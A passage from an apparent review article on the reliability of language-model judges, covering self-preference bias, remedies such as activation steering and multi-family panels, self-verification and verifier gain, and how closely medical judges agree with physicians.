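The leakage score compares a student's win rate under its own teacher with its average win rate under both teachers. If a student wins 60% of contests when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, the average is 50% and the score is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%. The table averages the scores over two benchmarks.

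| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the large leakage scores involve Gemini, while GPT-4o and Llama show almost no leakage. So training a model on a judge's output doesn't always raise its scores from that judge. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences.

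The score also doesn't show which judge is biased. When two students compete, every extra win for one is a loss for the other, so a gap between the judges counts equally for both. The main experiment had no human verdicts to show which judge was more accurate.

Other results also support a link with training. The bias grew with the teacher's share of the training data and was largest for the smallest students. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mostly pick up surface habits such as formatting. The judges struggled to recognise their students' text, so recognition doesn't seem necessary for this kind of favouritism. Chen and colleagues, who devised the DBG score, likewise found that a judge's later training data affects its self-preference.

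Family preference may have a similar origin. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation* reports, for example, that GPT-OSS-120B had a ratio of 8.95 for GPT-5's code, compared with 5.97 for its own. Some of that is probably because GPT-5's errors are hard to spot. *MLLM‑as‑a‑Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* reports that image-processing models in some families favour each other, possibly because they reuse components.

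The obvious remedy is to use a judge unrelated to the generator. This need not cost more, but it could lower accuracy if that judge is weaker. It is also hard to be sure that two models are unrelated, because developers rarely disclose their models' training data.

### Judging one quality at a time

Some remedies don't require knowing the cause. Yang and colleagues, who measured self-preference on answers of similar quality, had judges compare two answers on each of relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won on most of the five won overall. The idea is that a familiar style may sway a general impression more easily than five specific choices.

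The team tested the method on four of the study's 20 judges, all with strong self-preference, and their self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. Much of that average comes from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%. The other three must have improved by less than 20% on average.

When one answer was much better than the other, the judges identified it about as well as before. This suggests that the method did no obvious harm, but not that it made judging more accurate. The five-part verdict requires no retraining, but it costs more because its output is longer.

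The majority rule is a poor fit for medicine. A reply with the wrong dose could lose on accuracy and still win four to one by being more relevant, detailed, logical and clear. A medical version would need to let accuracy or safety override the other dimensions.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning was less effective, and in some cases slightly increased self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found something similar on IFEval. When they set a reasoning level for Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of using the default, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but it did not become more impartial, and its overestimation ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6.

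### Changing the judge's internal activations

Researchers with access to a model's internals can intervene more directly. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, used activation steering, which alters a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it uses to represent text. They recorded Llama-3.1-8B's activations while it gave biased and unbiased verdicts, and calculated the average difference between the two. Adding that difference to the activations during later judgments should push the model towards unbiased verdicts. They also tried using optimisation to find an adjustment.

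The judge compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three other models voted on which summary was better, and their majority vote was the reference label. The table shows how often each intervention reversed the judge's original vote. Ideally, the first column would be 100% and the others zero.

| Intervention | Wrong votes for itself reversed | Correct votes for itself reversed | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 reversed |
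|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, average difference | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering, optimised | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred verdicts | 49% | 11% | 8% |

Steering corrected nearly all the unjustified votes, but the first version also reversed most of the justified ones. It seems to have replaced a preference for the judge's own summaries with a preference for GPT-3.5's. Among the judge's votes for its own summaries, this version would raise accuracy only if at least 47% had been wrong before steering. For fine-tuning, the threshold is about 18%.

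A prompt warning the judge about self-preference corrected none of the unjustified votes. Steering adds little computation once the adjustment exists, but users can't steer a commercial model whose internals they can't access. The experiment also covered only one small judge and one task.

### Pulling judges towards a consensus

If judges have different biases, their average may be closer to the truth than most individual judges are. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, used this idea to correct judges without human labels. Ten models answered questions and judged one another's answers in pairs. Each judge's verdicts produced a set of Elo ratings, which come from chess and rise more after a win against a stronger opponent.

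A small neural network then adjusted how much each comparison changed the ratings. Its inputs included how closely each answer resembled the judge's own answer to the same question, a possible sign of self-preference. It was trained to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average across all ten judges.

On 100 new questions, the typical spread between judges fell by 63.4%, from 194 rating points to 71. The average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81, so the judges also became more accurate on average, although the method can make a very good judge slightly worse. Averaging the ten uncorrected judges gave a higher correlation, 0.89, so anyone who already has all ten sets of verdicts would do better to average them. The correction could be more useful for a single judge after training, though that judge would have to answer every question itself. These correlations concern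 ratings of whole models, so they don't show how well a corrected judge would choose among answers to one question.

Agreement is a risky target because judges can agree more while becoming less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues removed the information about the judge's own answer, the spread fell even further, to 66 points, but the correlation with human ratings dropped to 0.51, well below where it had started.

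Averaging judges' scores reduces error only to the extent that the judges err in different directions. Suppose five judges overrate a reply by 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 points because it is long. Replacing each score with the average removes their disagreement but leaves every score 8 points too high, which is the same average error as before.

### Panels from several model families

A judge panel also helps less when its members make some of the same errors. This is partly why the five-family panel described earlier reduced GPT-5's self-preference on code but did not eliminate it.

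Researchers measure the overlap with the effective number of judges,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and n judges count as n. If the judges always make the same errors, ρ is 1 and the whole panel is worth one judge.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open models are equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agree.

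Using judges from different model families helps to some extent. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, used 21 judges, each a combination of a model and a prompt. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt for the same model. The 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, yet the panel was still more accurate than any single member.

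The formula also limits how much a larger panel can help, because n_eff approaches 1/ρ as n grows. If errors have a correlation of 0.34 even between families, no panel can be worth more than about three independent judges, although each added judge raises the cost. A few judges from different families should therefore provide most of the benefit.

Disagreement within a panel is useful because the system can then refer the answer to a clinician. But if every member of a medical panel accepts the same wrong dose, the vote is unanimous and the answer goes to the patient. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports that all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

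## When one model both writes and judges

The simplest way to run best-of-N selection is to use one model as both generator and judge. This only makes sense if the model can identify a correct answer that it doesn't reliably generate.

### Why checking can be easier than answering

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three gaps between a model's ability to judge answers and its ability to write them. In a computational gap, an answer is easier to check than to produce. For example, a hard Sudoku can take an hour to fill in, but checking the finished grid only means looking for repeated digits. In an aesthetic gap, the model prefers better writing than it can produce. In a factual gap, it recognises a fact that it can't recall, much as a person may forget a name but pick it out of a list.

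To study the factual gap, Davidson and colleagues invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on sentences that contained them. The models learned to tell true statements of a fact from false ones before they could supply the fact. When training moved on to other material, their ability to supply the fact also disappeared sooner than their ability to tell true statements of it from false ones.

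Commercial models show the same gap. GPT-5.4 was right about 50% of the time when asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. When checking scores, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If it could reject its own wrong answers equally well, about 87% of the answers it accepted would be right. But the wrong scores in this test were not GPT-5.4's own guesses, which would probably look more plausible to it.

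The judge can also work under better conditions than the generator. *VeriHarness* (2026), a paper on checking in long tasks, points out that a judge can see several candidates and investigate where they disagree. The judge can also focus on one claim at a time, or look up a source for it.

### When the model doesn't know the answer

A model can check a Sudoku using only the rules, but a model that doesn't know the correct dose of a drug is badly placed to write an answer about it or to judge one. For example, Davidson and colleagues found that models could neither recall nor recognise the numbers from older lottery draws, which get little coverage in text.

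Changing facts cause a different problem. After training on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. A medical model might likewise recommend the current dose of a drug but approve an answer that gives an outdated dose.

A judge with no easier way to check an answer may solve the question again and see if the results match. Suppose a model gives the right dose 60% of the time and the same wrong dose the other 40%. If it judges answers this way, it will accept 60% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, so 69% of the answers it accepts will be right (0.36 / 0.52). If the model is right only 40% of the time, that figure falls to 31%. Like majority voting, this method reinforces whatever answer the model already tends to give.

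Checking an answer can be much easier for a model than producing one on some scientific tasks, but not on others. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), models almost never produced a valid reading frame, a stretch of genetic code that meets certain rules, but several could tell valid frames from invalid ones. With networks of electrical resistors, the models failed to work out the circuit and also made systematic errors when checking answers about it.

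### Author bias and shared error

If the judge wrote all the candidates, a fixed bonus for its own work does not change their ranking, just as general leniency does not, unless scores reach the top of the scale. On a 100-point scale, a ten-point bonus would create a tie at 100 between answers that deserve 96 and 91. The bonus may also be uneven, which could change the ranking. Wataoka and colleagues found that several judges overrated predictable text, and some of a model's candidates will be more predictable to it than others.

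Author bias does more damage when the candidates come from several models and one of those models is the judge. Ansari and colleagues tested such a mixed pool and found that every judge favoured its own medical answers. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientists' requests to AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own work 0.83 points more than its usual strictness and the other judges' scores would predict, about twice the gap between first and second place. Grok 4.5 gave itself only 0.11 points extra. Such a bonus, like leniency, also matters if the system has a fixed pass mark.

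When all the candidates come from one model, the main danger is *shared error*, where the judge accepts mistakes it would make itself. In the earlier dosing example, a judge that would itself give the wrong dose of 450 mg will prefer candidates that give it, even if the judge isn't told which model wrote them.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a theoretical paper on systems with several models, expresses the loss as

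q_eff = q(1 − ρ),

where q is the judge's chance of catching an error that is unrelated to its own, and ρ is the correlation between its errors and the generator's. With ρ = 0.5, a judge that would catch 80% of unrelated errors catches only 40%. The paper suggests that ρ is lower when the judge starts in a fresh session, but treats this as a hypothesis.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for shared error in medicine. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, then judged their own answers in a fresh session. On average, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. Each model also judged wrong answers from the other five, without being told which model had written them. After correcting for each judge's leniency and for how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had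 written it. At those odds, a judge that accepts half of other models' errors would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

Another test suggests that this is shared error, though it could be author bias. Jin and colleagues had the models answer the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, and 79.0% of the time they made the same mistake. The models can't have repeated these mistakes because they favoured text they recognised.

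In a five-round test, each model also used its own verdicts as feedback to improve its answers, but the models corrected at most 6% of the answers that started out wrong. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of those answers were still wrong at the end, and the model accepted them.

In a narrower check, a model identified one visible difference between its answer and a rival, then looked for that feature in the image without seeing either answer. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong acceptances but also 12.1% of the right ones. By these figures, the share of accepted answers that were right would have risen only from about 43% to 46%.

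Plausibility also affects what a judge accepts. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) gave a model wrong answers that it had not written. The model changed 99% of the answers unrelated to the question, but only 75% of the most tempting ones.

### Verifier gain

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure a judge's value with *verifier gain*, the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the generator's accuracy. Let p be the generator's accuracy, T the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and F the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The judge's precision, described earlier, is then

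pT / (pT + (1 − p)F),

and verifier gain is this figure minus p.

Suppose a generator writes 100 answers, 60 of them right, and a judge accepts 90% of the right ones (54). If the judge also accepts 30% of the 40 wrong answers (12), then 54 of the 66 accepted answers are right, a precision of 81.8%. That is 21.8 points above the generator's 60% accuracy. If the judge instead accepts 80% of the wrong answers (32), then 54 of the 86 accepted answers are right, and the precision of 62.8% is a gain of only 2.8 points.

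The gain is zero whenever T and F are equal, because the judge then accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. A judge that accepts every answer therefore produces no gain, even if it looks accurate.

Lu and colleagues consider a system that keeps generating answers until the judge accepts one, and argue that with enough attempts its accuracy approaches the judge's precision. This is true if all questions are equally hard, but otherwise it can be far too optimistic. Suppose a generator always gets half the questions right and always gets the other half wrong, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The judge's precision is 75%, which is 25 points higher than the generator's accuracy. But a system that retries until the judge accepts an answer will eventually return a wrong answer to every hard question, so its accuracy will still be 50%.

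The system gains the 25 points only if it can decline to answer, for example by referring a question to a clinician after one rejection. Verifier gain correlated with the actual improvement in a trial with 144 generator-judge pairs and up to ten attempts per question. This makes it useful for comparing judges, but it doesn't reliably predict how much accuracy will rise.

### Thirty-seven models on nine benchmarks

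Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used nine benchmarks, which covered school and competition mathematics, matrix multiplication, Sudoku, logic puzzles, common sense, and knowledge of the natural and social sciences. The judge saw a question and an answer that was described only as a student's. It reasoned about the answer before deciding whether it was correct.

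In the main comparison of 21 models, gains were smallest when models judged their own answers, somewhat larger when they judged answers from their own family, and largest when they judged answers from other families. Models that solved more problems were more accurate judges overall, but they also accepted more of the wrong answers that they or closely related models had written.

Lu and colleagues suggest that newer reasoning models gain little from judging themselves because they already check their work while solving a problem. They found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The older families gained something from judging themselves and the newer ones almost nothing, which fits the explanation. However, writing "wait" doesn't prove that a model checked anything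 successfully, and the families differ in other ways.

Judges also accepted more of another model's wrong answers when their own solutions resembled that model's. Because no model judged its own answers in this analysis, the result suggests that the problem extends beyond models recognising their own text.

However, the advantage of using a judge from another family may be smaller than it looks. A judge can add at most 10 points when the generator is right 90% of the time, but up to 60 when it is right 40% of the time. When a strong model judges its own answers, the generator is also strong, but the other families include many weak generators, so part of the larger gain may come from judging weaker models. Someone who has already chosen a generator needs to compare different judges on that generator's answers, which these averages don't show.

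The study also treats DeepSeek and Qwen as separate families, although its DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further. If related models share errors, this classification would make judging across families look less useful than it is.

Gains were larger on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on knowledge tests, where checking an answer requires much the same knowledge as producing it. Many medical questions are probably more like the knowledge tests.

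### Tests on 2026 models

All 37 models are open and fairly small by the standards of late 2026, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as writers and judges of university-level proofs. Experts marked each of 888 model-written proofs as valid or invalid. GPT-5.5 accepted 79% of the valid proofs and 27% of the invalid ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs and 62% of the invalid ones.

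On doctoral-level problems, GPT-5.5 wrote a valid proof 49% of the time and Claude 40%. Putting these figures into the formula gives a verifier gain of about 25 points for GPT-5.5 and 11 for Claude. These estimates assume that each model can spot errors in its own proofs as easily as in the benchmark's proofs, which is doubtful because a model may miss the same errors when judging that it made when writing.

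Kong and colleagues conclude that a model can miss a kind of error that it seldom makes itself, so shared error doesn't explain every wrong acceptance. Faulty reasoning and gaps in structure accounted for 30% of GPT-5.5's own failed proofs, but for 88% of the invalid proofs that it accepted.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared judges on 30 pieces of code and text, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. GPT-5.4 was not significantly better at finding the errors than Claude was in a fresh session. But the two models found partly different errors, so one review by each caught 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude caught 42.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than one review by each model.

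We can learn little about shared error from these results, because Claude was looking for planted errors rather than its own. The original outputs of Claude's reviews are also missing, so nobody can check the records against them.

A second model can also look useful just because it is better at the task. In *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, Shu (2026) had GPT-4o-mini answer each of 190 hard mathematics problems seven times, then replaced one of the seven votes with a vote from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Where a single vote decided the result, accuracy rose by 24.2 points. Replacing the vote with another from GPT-4o-mini made no difference on average.

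But DeepSeek was right 86% of the time and GPT-4o-mini only 64%. When the two swapped roles, the outside vote lowered accuracy in close cases by 11.2 points. Shu had marked each vote only as right or wrong, which requires an answer key. When the votes were for final answers, as in ordinary majority voting, the loss shrank to 0.9 points and was not significant.

Judges from different families can still share errors. On HealthBench, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that three language models repeated 55.8% of another judge's errors, compared with 27.5% expected if the errors were independent. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding. If overlap means shared errors as a fraction of all errors, and the judges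 err equally often, a 20.6% overlap means each judge repeats about a third of another's errors. A judge from another family may therefore catch many errors that the generator would miss, but far from all of them.

### Two hundred candidates with fifty checks each

The best evidence that a model can usefully judge its own answers comes from *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025). Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 candidate answers to each question and checked each candidate up to 50 times. In every check, the model rewrote the candidate as a formal proof, searched it for errors and decided whether the final answer was right. A candidate's score was the share of checks it passed. If the top three scores were within five percentage points and the answers differed, the model compared the candidates in pairs, 100 times per pair.

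The table shows how many questions each method answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Questions | One answer | Most common of 200 | Self-judged best of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH | 500 | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 63 | 75 | 97 |

Self-judging beat majority voting on all four benchmarks. On AIME, perfect selection would have solved 11 problems, so recovery was about 70%, although this is one run on only 15 questions. On MATH, recovery was about 59%, compared with 49% for voting.

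On one AIME problem, only one of the 200 candidates had the right answer, 601, while 124 answered 1, so majority voting returned 1. The judge gave the correct candidate a score of 0.98 and those answering 1 no more than 0.36, which shows that it was not merely repeating the generator's usual mistake.

Without pairwise comparisons, self-judging solved 457 of the MATH problems, three fewer than majority voting. Comparisons help because a difference between two solutions shows the judge where an error might be, and models are better at recognising an error when directed to its location.

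Zhao and colleagues also found that, on questions with at least one right candidate, the judge's accuracy rose with the number of candidates. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to include a right answer with a clear, complete solution, which is easier to check. Over-optimisation is the opposite effect, in which a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that fools the judge.

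The full procedure would cost about $650 per question, or $200 if the system discarded weak candidates early. Using the smaller, weaker Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge lowered the cost to $12, but the system then solved only 456 MATH problems and 119 from LiveBench Math, fewer than when the generator judged its own answers.

Simple prompts worked much worse. Zhao and colleagues built a separate test from cases left over from the main experiment. GPT-4o flagged only 31% of the wrong answers in it, while o1-preview, a reasoning model, flagged 69%.

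### How both results can be true

Zhao's team tested only mathematics and logic, where Lu and colleagues also found the largest gains. They also used a 2024 non-reasoning model, so its answers may have contained errors that a later check could catch, as those of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 did. A 2026 model that already checks its work might gain less from the same procedure.

Lu and colleagues also measured the judge with only one verdict per answer, while the Gemini system used up to 50, followed by direct comparisons. Repeating the verdict averages out random errors and turns a yes-or-no judgment into a finer score, but it doesn't remove shared errors.

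The two studies also used the verdicts differently. Verifier gain depends on whether a judge accepts an answer, while Zhao's system only needed to rank the right answer first. In the problem with the answer 601, 25 other candidates gave wrong answers with listed scores of 0.52 and 0.76. A pass mark of 0.5 could have accepted all of them along with the right one, for a precision of 4%, but the ranking still put the right answer first. A judge that is too lenient towards its own work can therefore have a poor verifier gain and still select well.

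More checking is less likely to help with factual questions. Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning effort barely changed how well GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 checked facts overall, and made OpenAI's models more likely to accept statements, whether right or wrong. Comparing two medical answers can show that their doses differ, but the judge still has to know the right dose or look it up.

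## How closely medical judges agree with physicians

Researchers test whether a model judge has enough medical knowledge by having it grade answers that physicians have already graded, then comparing the verdicts. The results range from near-physician agreement to a judge that approved every answer it scored that physicians had failed.

### What counts as agreement

Raw agreement is the share of verdicts that match. It can be high simply because nearly all the answers deserve the same verdict. Suppose two physicians each mark 14% of a weak model's answers as correct, and their verdicts match 89% of the time. Two people marking at random at those rates would still match 76% of the time (0.14² + 0.86²). Cohen's kappa, described earlier, removes this chance agreement:

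κ = (0.89 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) = 0.54.

Other coefficients make different assumptions about chance agreement. PABAK, a version of kappa that assumes an even split between "correct" and "incorrect", gives 0.78 for the same verdicts. Gwet's coefficient, which uses a lower estimate of chance agreement when one verdict dominates, gives 0.86. A coefficient of 0.8 in one study may therefore mean no better agreement than 0.55 in another study that used a different coefficient.

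For scores on a scale, weighted kappa penalizes a three-point disagreement more than a one-point disagreement. Correlation doesn't show whether a judge is consistently stricter or more lenient than physicians.

Disagreement among physicians limits how well any judge can do, because a judge can match only one of two opposite verdicts. The usual benchmark is therefore how well physicians agree with each other, which can be calculated in more than one way. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked the same 1,000 answers. The average kappa between two physicians was 0.61. Between one physician and the majority verdict of the other nine, it was 0.71, because a majority vote evens out individual mistakes and habits. A judge with a kappa of 0.65 would therefore exceed the first benchmark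 but not the second. The second is fairer, since studies usually compare the judge with a consensus.

### Short answers and supplied facts

The questions in the German study came from flashcards that medical students use to revise. Five models filled the single gap in each question with a word or short term. Nine judges, including those five models, then marked the answers. Like the physicians, the judges could see the flashcard's answer, so much of their task was recognising equivalent terms. Under the marking guidelines, for example, phylloquinone is correct where the flashcard has vitamin K.

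The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' consensus, compared with 0.709 for a physician. (HealthBench's 0.709 was a macro-F1 score, so the match is a coincidence.) GPT-5.4 Mini came next with 0.616, and Gemma 3 4B was last with 0.327. A panel of five judges did no better than Gemini 3 Flash alone, even though Philipp and colleagues had picked the best combination using the same questions.

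Judges can also do well on longer answers if they have the relevant facts. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) studied a Mayo Clinic assistant that answers surgical patients' questions. Physicians reviewed 1,285 exchanges with 112 patients and recorded whether each question was within the assistant's scope and whether the assistant had handled it properly. The judge made the same two decisions using the clinic's approved guidance, and its classification matched the physicians' in 93.1% of exchanges (κ = 0.85).

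The assistant and the judge both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Physicians rated 72% of all the responses as correct, and 96% of those the judge accepted, a verifier gain of 24 points. But the judge could consult guidance that the assistant hadn't retrieved, and some of the bad responses were failures to find any answer, which are presumably easier to spot than a wrong dose. Even so, the judge accepted 35 of the 357 responses that physicians had marked as wrong, or about one in ten.

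### When a judge is unsure

Philipp and colleagues told physicians and judges to abstain if they lacked the expertise to mark an answer. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. The two judges that agreed most with the physicians, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, never abstained in 19,000 answers. The two that agreed least, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B, abstained most often, but their abstention rates did not rise steadily as questions got harder.

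A system that refers doubtful answers to a clinician therefore can't rely on the judge to flag them. However, the judges in this study ran at their lowest reasoning settings and might abstain more often at higher ones. The study also didn't test whether judges abstained on the answers they would otherwise have marked wrongly.

### Scoring clinical reasoning

For longer diagnostic and management answers, agreement varies much more. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) collected 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to answers by clinicians and models. They compared commercial judges with PrecepTron, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model they trained on some of these scores. The table gives the percentage of answers on which each judge agreed with the physicians. Agreement means scoring within one point on a scale from 0 to 5 for the two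 diagnosis tasks, and within 10% of full marks for the others.

| Task | Physicians with each other | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | PrecepTron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, published puzzle cases | 92 | 74 | 83 | 87 | 92 |
| Diagnosis, emergency department | 88 | 91 | 86 | 87 | 91 |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 67 | 28 | 68 | 30 | 61 |
| Management decisions | 95 | 84 | 80 | 71 | 80 |
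| Consultation notes | 77 | 82 | 78 | 75 | 81 |

No judge matched the physicians on every task, and doing well on one task didn't predict doing well on another. Claude did better than the other commercial judges on consultation notes but the worst of any judge on diagnostic reasoning. Much of that failure came from strict scoring. Physicians and Gemini both gave the diagnostic reasoning answers 74% of full marks on average, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. A gap that large is enough to put a typical score outside the 10% margin.

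The judges also look slightly better than they are beside the physicians' column, because that column compares individual physicians with each other. The judges' columns compare each judge with an agreed or average score where several physicians had marked an answer.

Two judges can score the same answers very differently because a rubric leaves room for interpretation. In *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence* (2026), Dinc and Ardic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o score answers to 40 cases about treating blood vessels. Claude gave Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers 431 of 480 points, while GPT-4o gave them 273. In at least 15 cases, Gemini answered about the wrong patient. Claude tended to give these answers partial credit for sound reasoning, and GPT-4o gave them almost no credit.

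No physicians scored these answers, so the study can't establish which judge was closer to expert opinion, although advice about another person's aneurysm doesn't help the patient. Dinc and Ardic report an agreement coefficient of 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement. This coefficient is less dependable than the totals because they had lost some of GPT-4o's individual scores and reconstructed them from the totals.

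### Training a judge on physicians' scores

Buckley and colleagues trained PrecepTron on only 2 to 46 cases per task, and its agreement with physicians rose on all five tasks. Agreement increased from 82% to 92% on the puzzle cases and from 46% to 61% on diagnostic reasoning. Changing the prompt was less reliable. When they instead put five scored examples in the prompt, agreement on consultation notes fell from 76% to 67%.

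Their experiments also show that raw agreement can mislead. One version of the judge was trained mostly on the common, high scores and drifted towards giving the most common ones. It agreed with physicians on 77% of consultation notes, almost as often as a version trained on a balanced mix (79%), but its kappa was only 0.51, compared with 0.72 for the balanced version.

A trained judge also learns the scoring habits of the physicians who marked its training examples. In one test, GPT-5 was given only the opening words of a case, which described a 70-year-old woman with a racing heart and fatigue. It suggested an overactive thyroid and two heart rhythm disorders. The woman had an abnormal passage between her oesophagus and the sac around her heart. PrecepTron gave the answer 5 out of 5, a score meant for lists that include the correct diagnosis. Buckley and colleagues suggest that the physicians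 may have been lenient in the same way.

They recommend the following protocol for putting a judge into use on a new clinical task:

1. Settle the rubric and have physicians score 50 to 100 answers. Include poor, middling and good answers, and have at least two physicians score each one.
2. Choose several candidate judges. If patient data can't leave the hospital, use models that run locally.
3. Test the judges on cases kept out of training. Compare their agreement with the agreement between physicians, look at which scores they confuse, and read some of their output. Check whether they favour long answers, AI-written answers or answers from their own model family.
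4. If agreement is too low, train the judge on the physicians' scores instead of rewriting the prompt.
5. Report the model version, prompts, training data and both agreement figures.

The advice against relying on prompts comes from tests on one open model, so it may not apply to stronger judges. The third step is sound for any judge, because results from one clinical task don't carry over to the next.

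### Criteria that judges get wrong

An average over a whole rubric can hide large errors on individual criteria. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked at each criterion separately. They used 524 questions from Rwandan community health workers, each with answers from five models and a local clinician. Six other Rwandan clinicians and five model judges then rated about 3,000 answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. The clinicians worked in pairs and discussed any scores that differed by more than a point.

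A judge counted as matching the clinicians on a criterion if its average score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched them on four of the 11 criteria. The best panel, whose weights the researchers had fitted to the same data, matched them on five. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too generous on eight criteria, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight.

All the judges failed at scoring demographic bias, which covers unfair treatment based on age, sex, ethnicity or income. They gave almost every answer full marks, while the clinicians found bias in some. The criterion would therefore have had almost no effect on a best-of-N choice.

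The four matches show only that Claude was about as strict as the clinicians on average. A judge could match that average and still give its highest scores to the wrong answers. On individual answers, the average weighted kappa was only 0.22 between a judge and a clinician, compared with 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.53 between two judges. A panel of these judges could therefore agree fairly well with one another and still disagree with the clinicians.

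The judges also did somewhat worse in Kinyarwanda, the language in which the health workers had written their questions. Scores from Claude, GPT-5 and MedGemma were 0.05 to 0.24 points further from the clinicians' scores than they had been in English, though GPT-OSS's scores were closer. Model judges are attractive because they are much cheaper than clinicians. Claude, the most expensive, cost about 12 cents per answer, compared with $9.17 for a clinician.

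The model judges were less critical of excess text than the clinicians were, and all of them except GPT-5 were too lenient about irrelevant content. When an answer was one standard deviation longer, the odds of a higher rating were 3.4 times as high from Gemini and 2.6 times as high from Claude, but only 1.2 times as high from the clinicians.

Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, found something similar in documents from a German university hospital. They tested six open models, because European privacy law restricts sending patient records to outside companies. One of the better judges, GPT-OSS-120B, scored summaries of medical reports on a five-point scale. It rated their conciseness 1.3 points higher than clinicians did and their accuracy 0.7 points higher, but their thoroughness 0.5 points lower. It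 therefore favoured fuller text than clinicians want and was too lenient on accuracy. Across these and a set of nursing summaries, its scores differed from the clinicians' 57% of the time, counting even one-point differences.

Pakull and colleagues also tried giving the judges the detailed definitions used to train the human raters, which made every judge's scores less accurate. Human-written criteria helped a great deal in RubricBench, but those criteria listed what the answer to one particular question should contain, while the German definitions explained general qualities such as thoroughness. It may be easier for judges to check for a named warning sign than to apply a profession's idea of a thorough summary.

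The judges' scores were slightly closer to the clinicians' median on items where the clinicians were unanimous than on other items. The audit's most alarming claim is that the judges diverged most from clinicians on those unanimous items. That result is partly due to its measure, which penalises a wrong score more heavily when every clinician gave the same one.

### Dangerous errors behind a good average

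When dangerous errors are rare, a judge can miss many of them and still agree with physicians most of the time. Pakull and colleagues tested judges on 710 sections of letters that explained treatment recommendations to cancer patients, in which two oncologists had marked the serious errors. The judges' agreement with the oncologists was high, with a median Gwet coefficient of about 0.84, but individual judges found anywhere from 13% to 90% of the serious errors. The judge that found 90% had the lowest agreement, 0.52, because it also flagged many sound sections.

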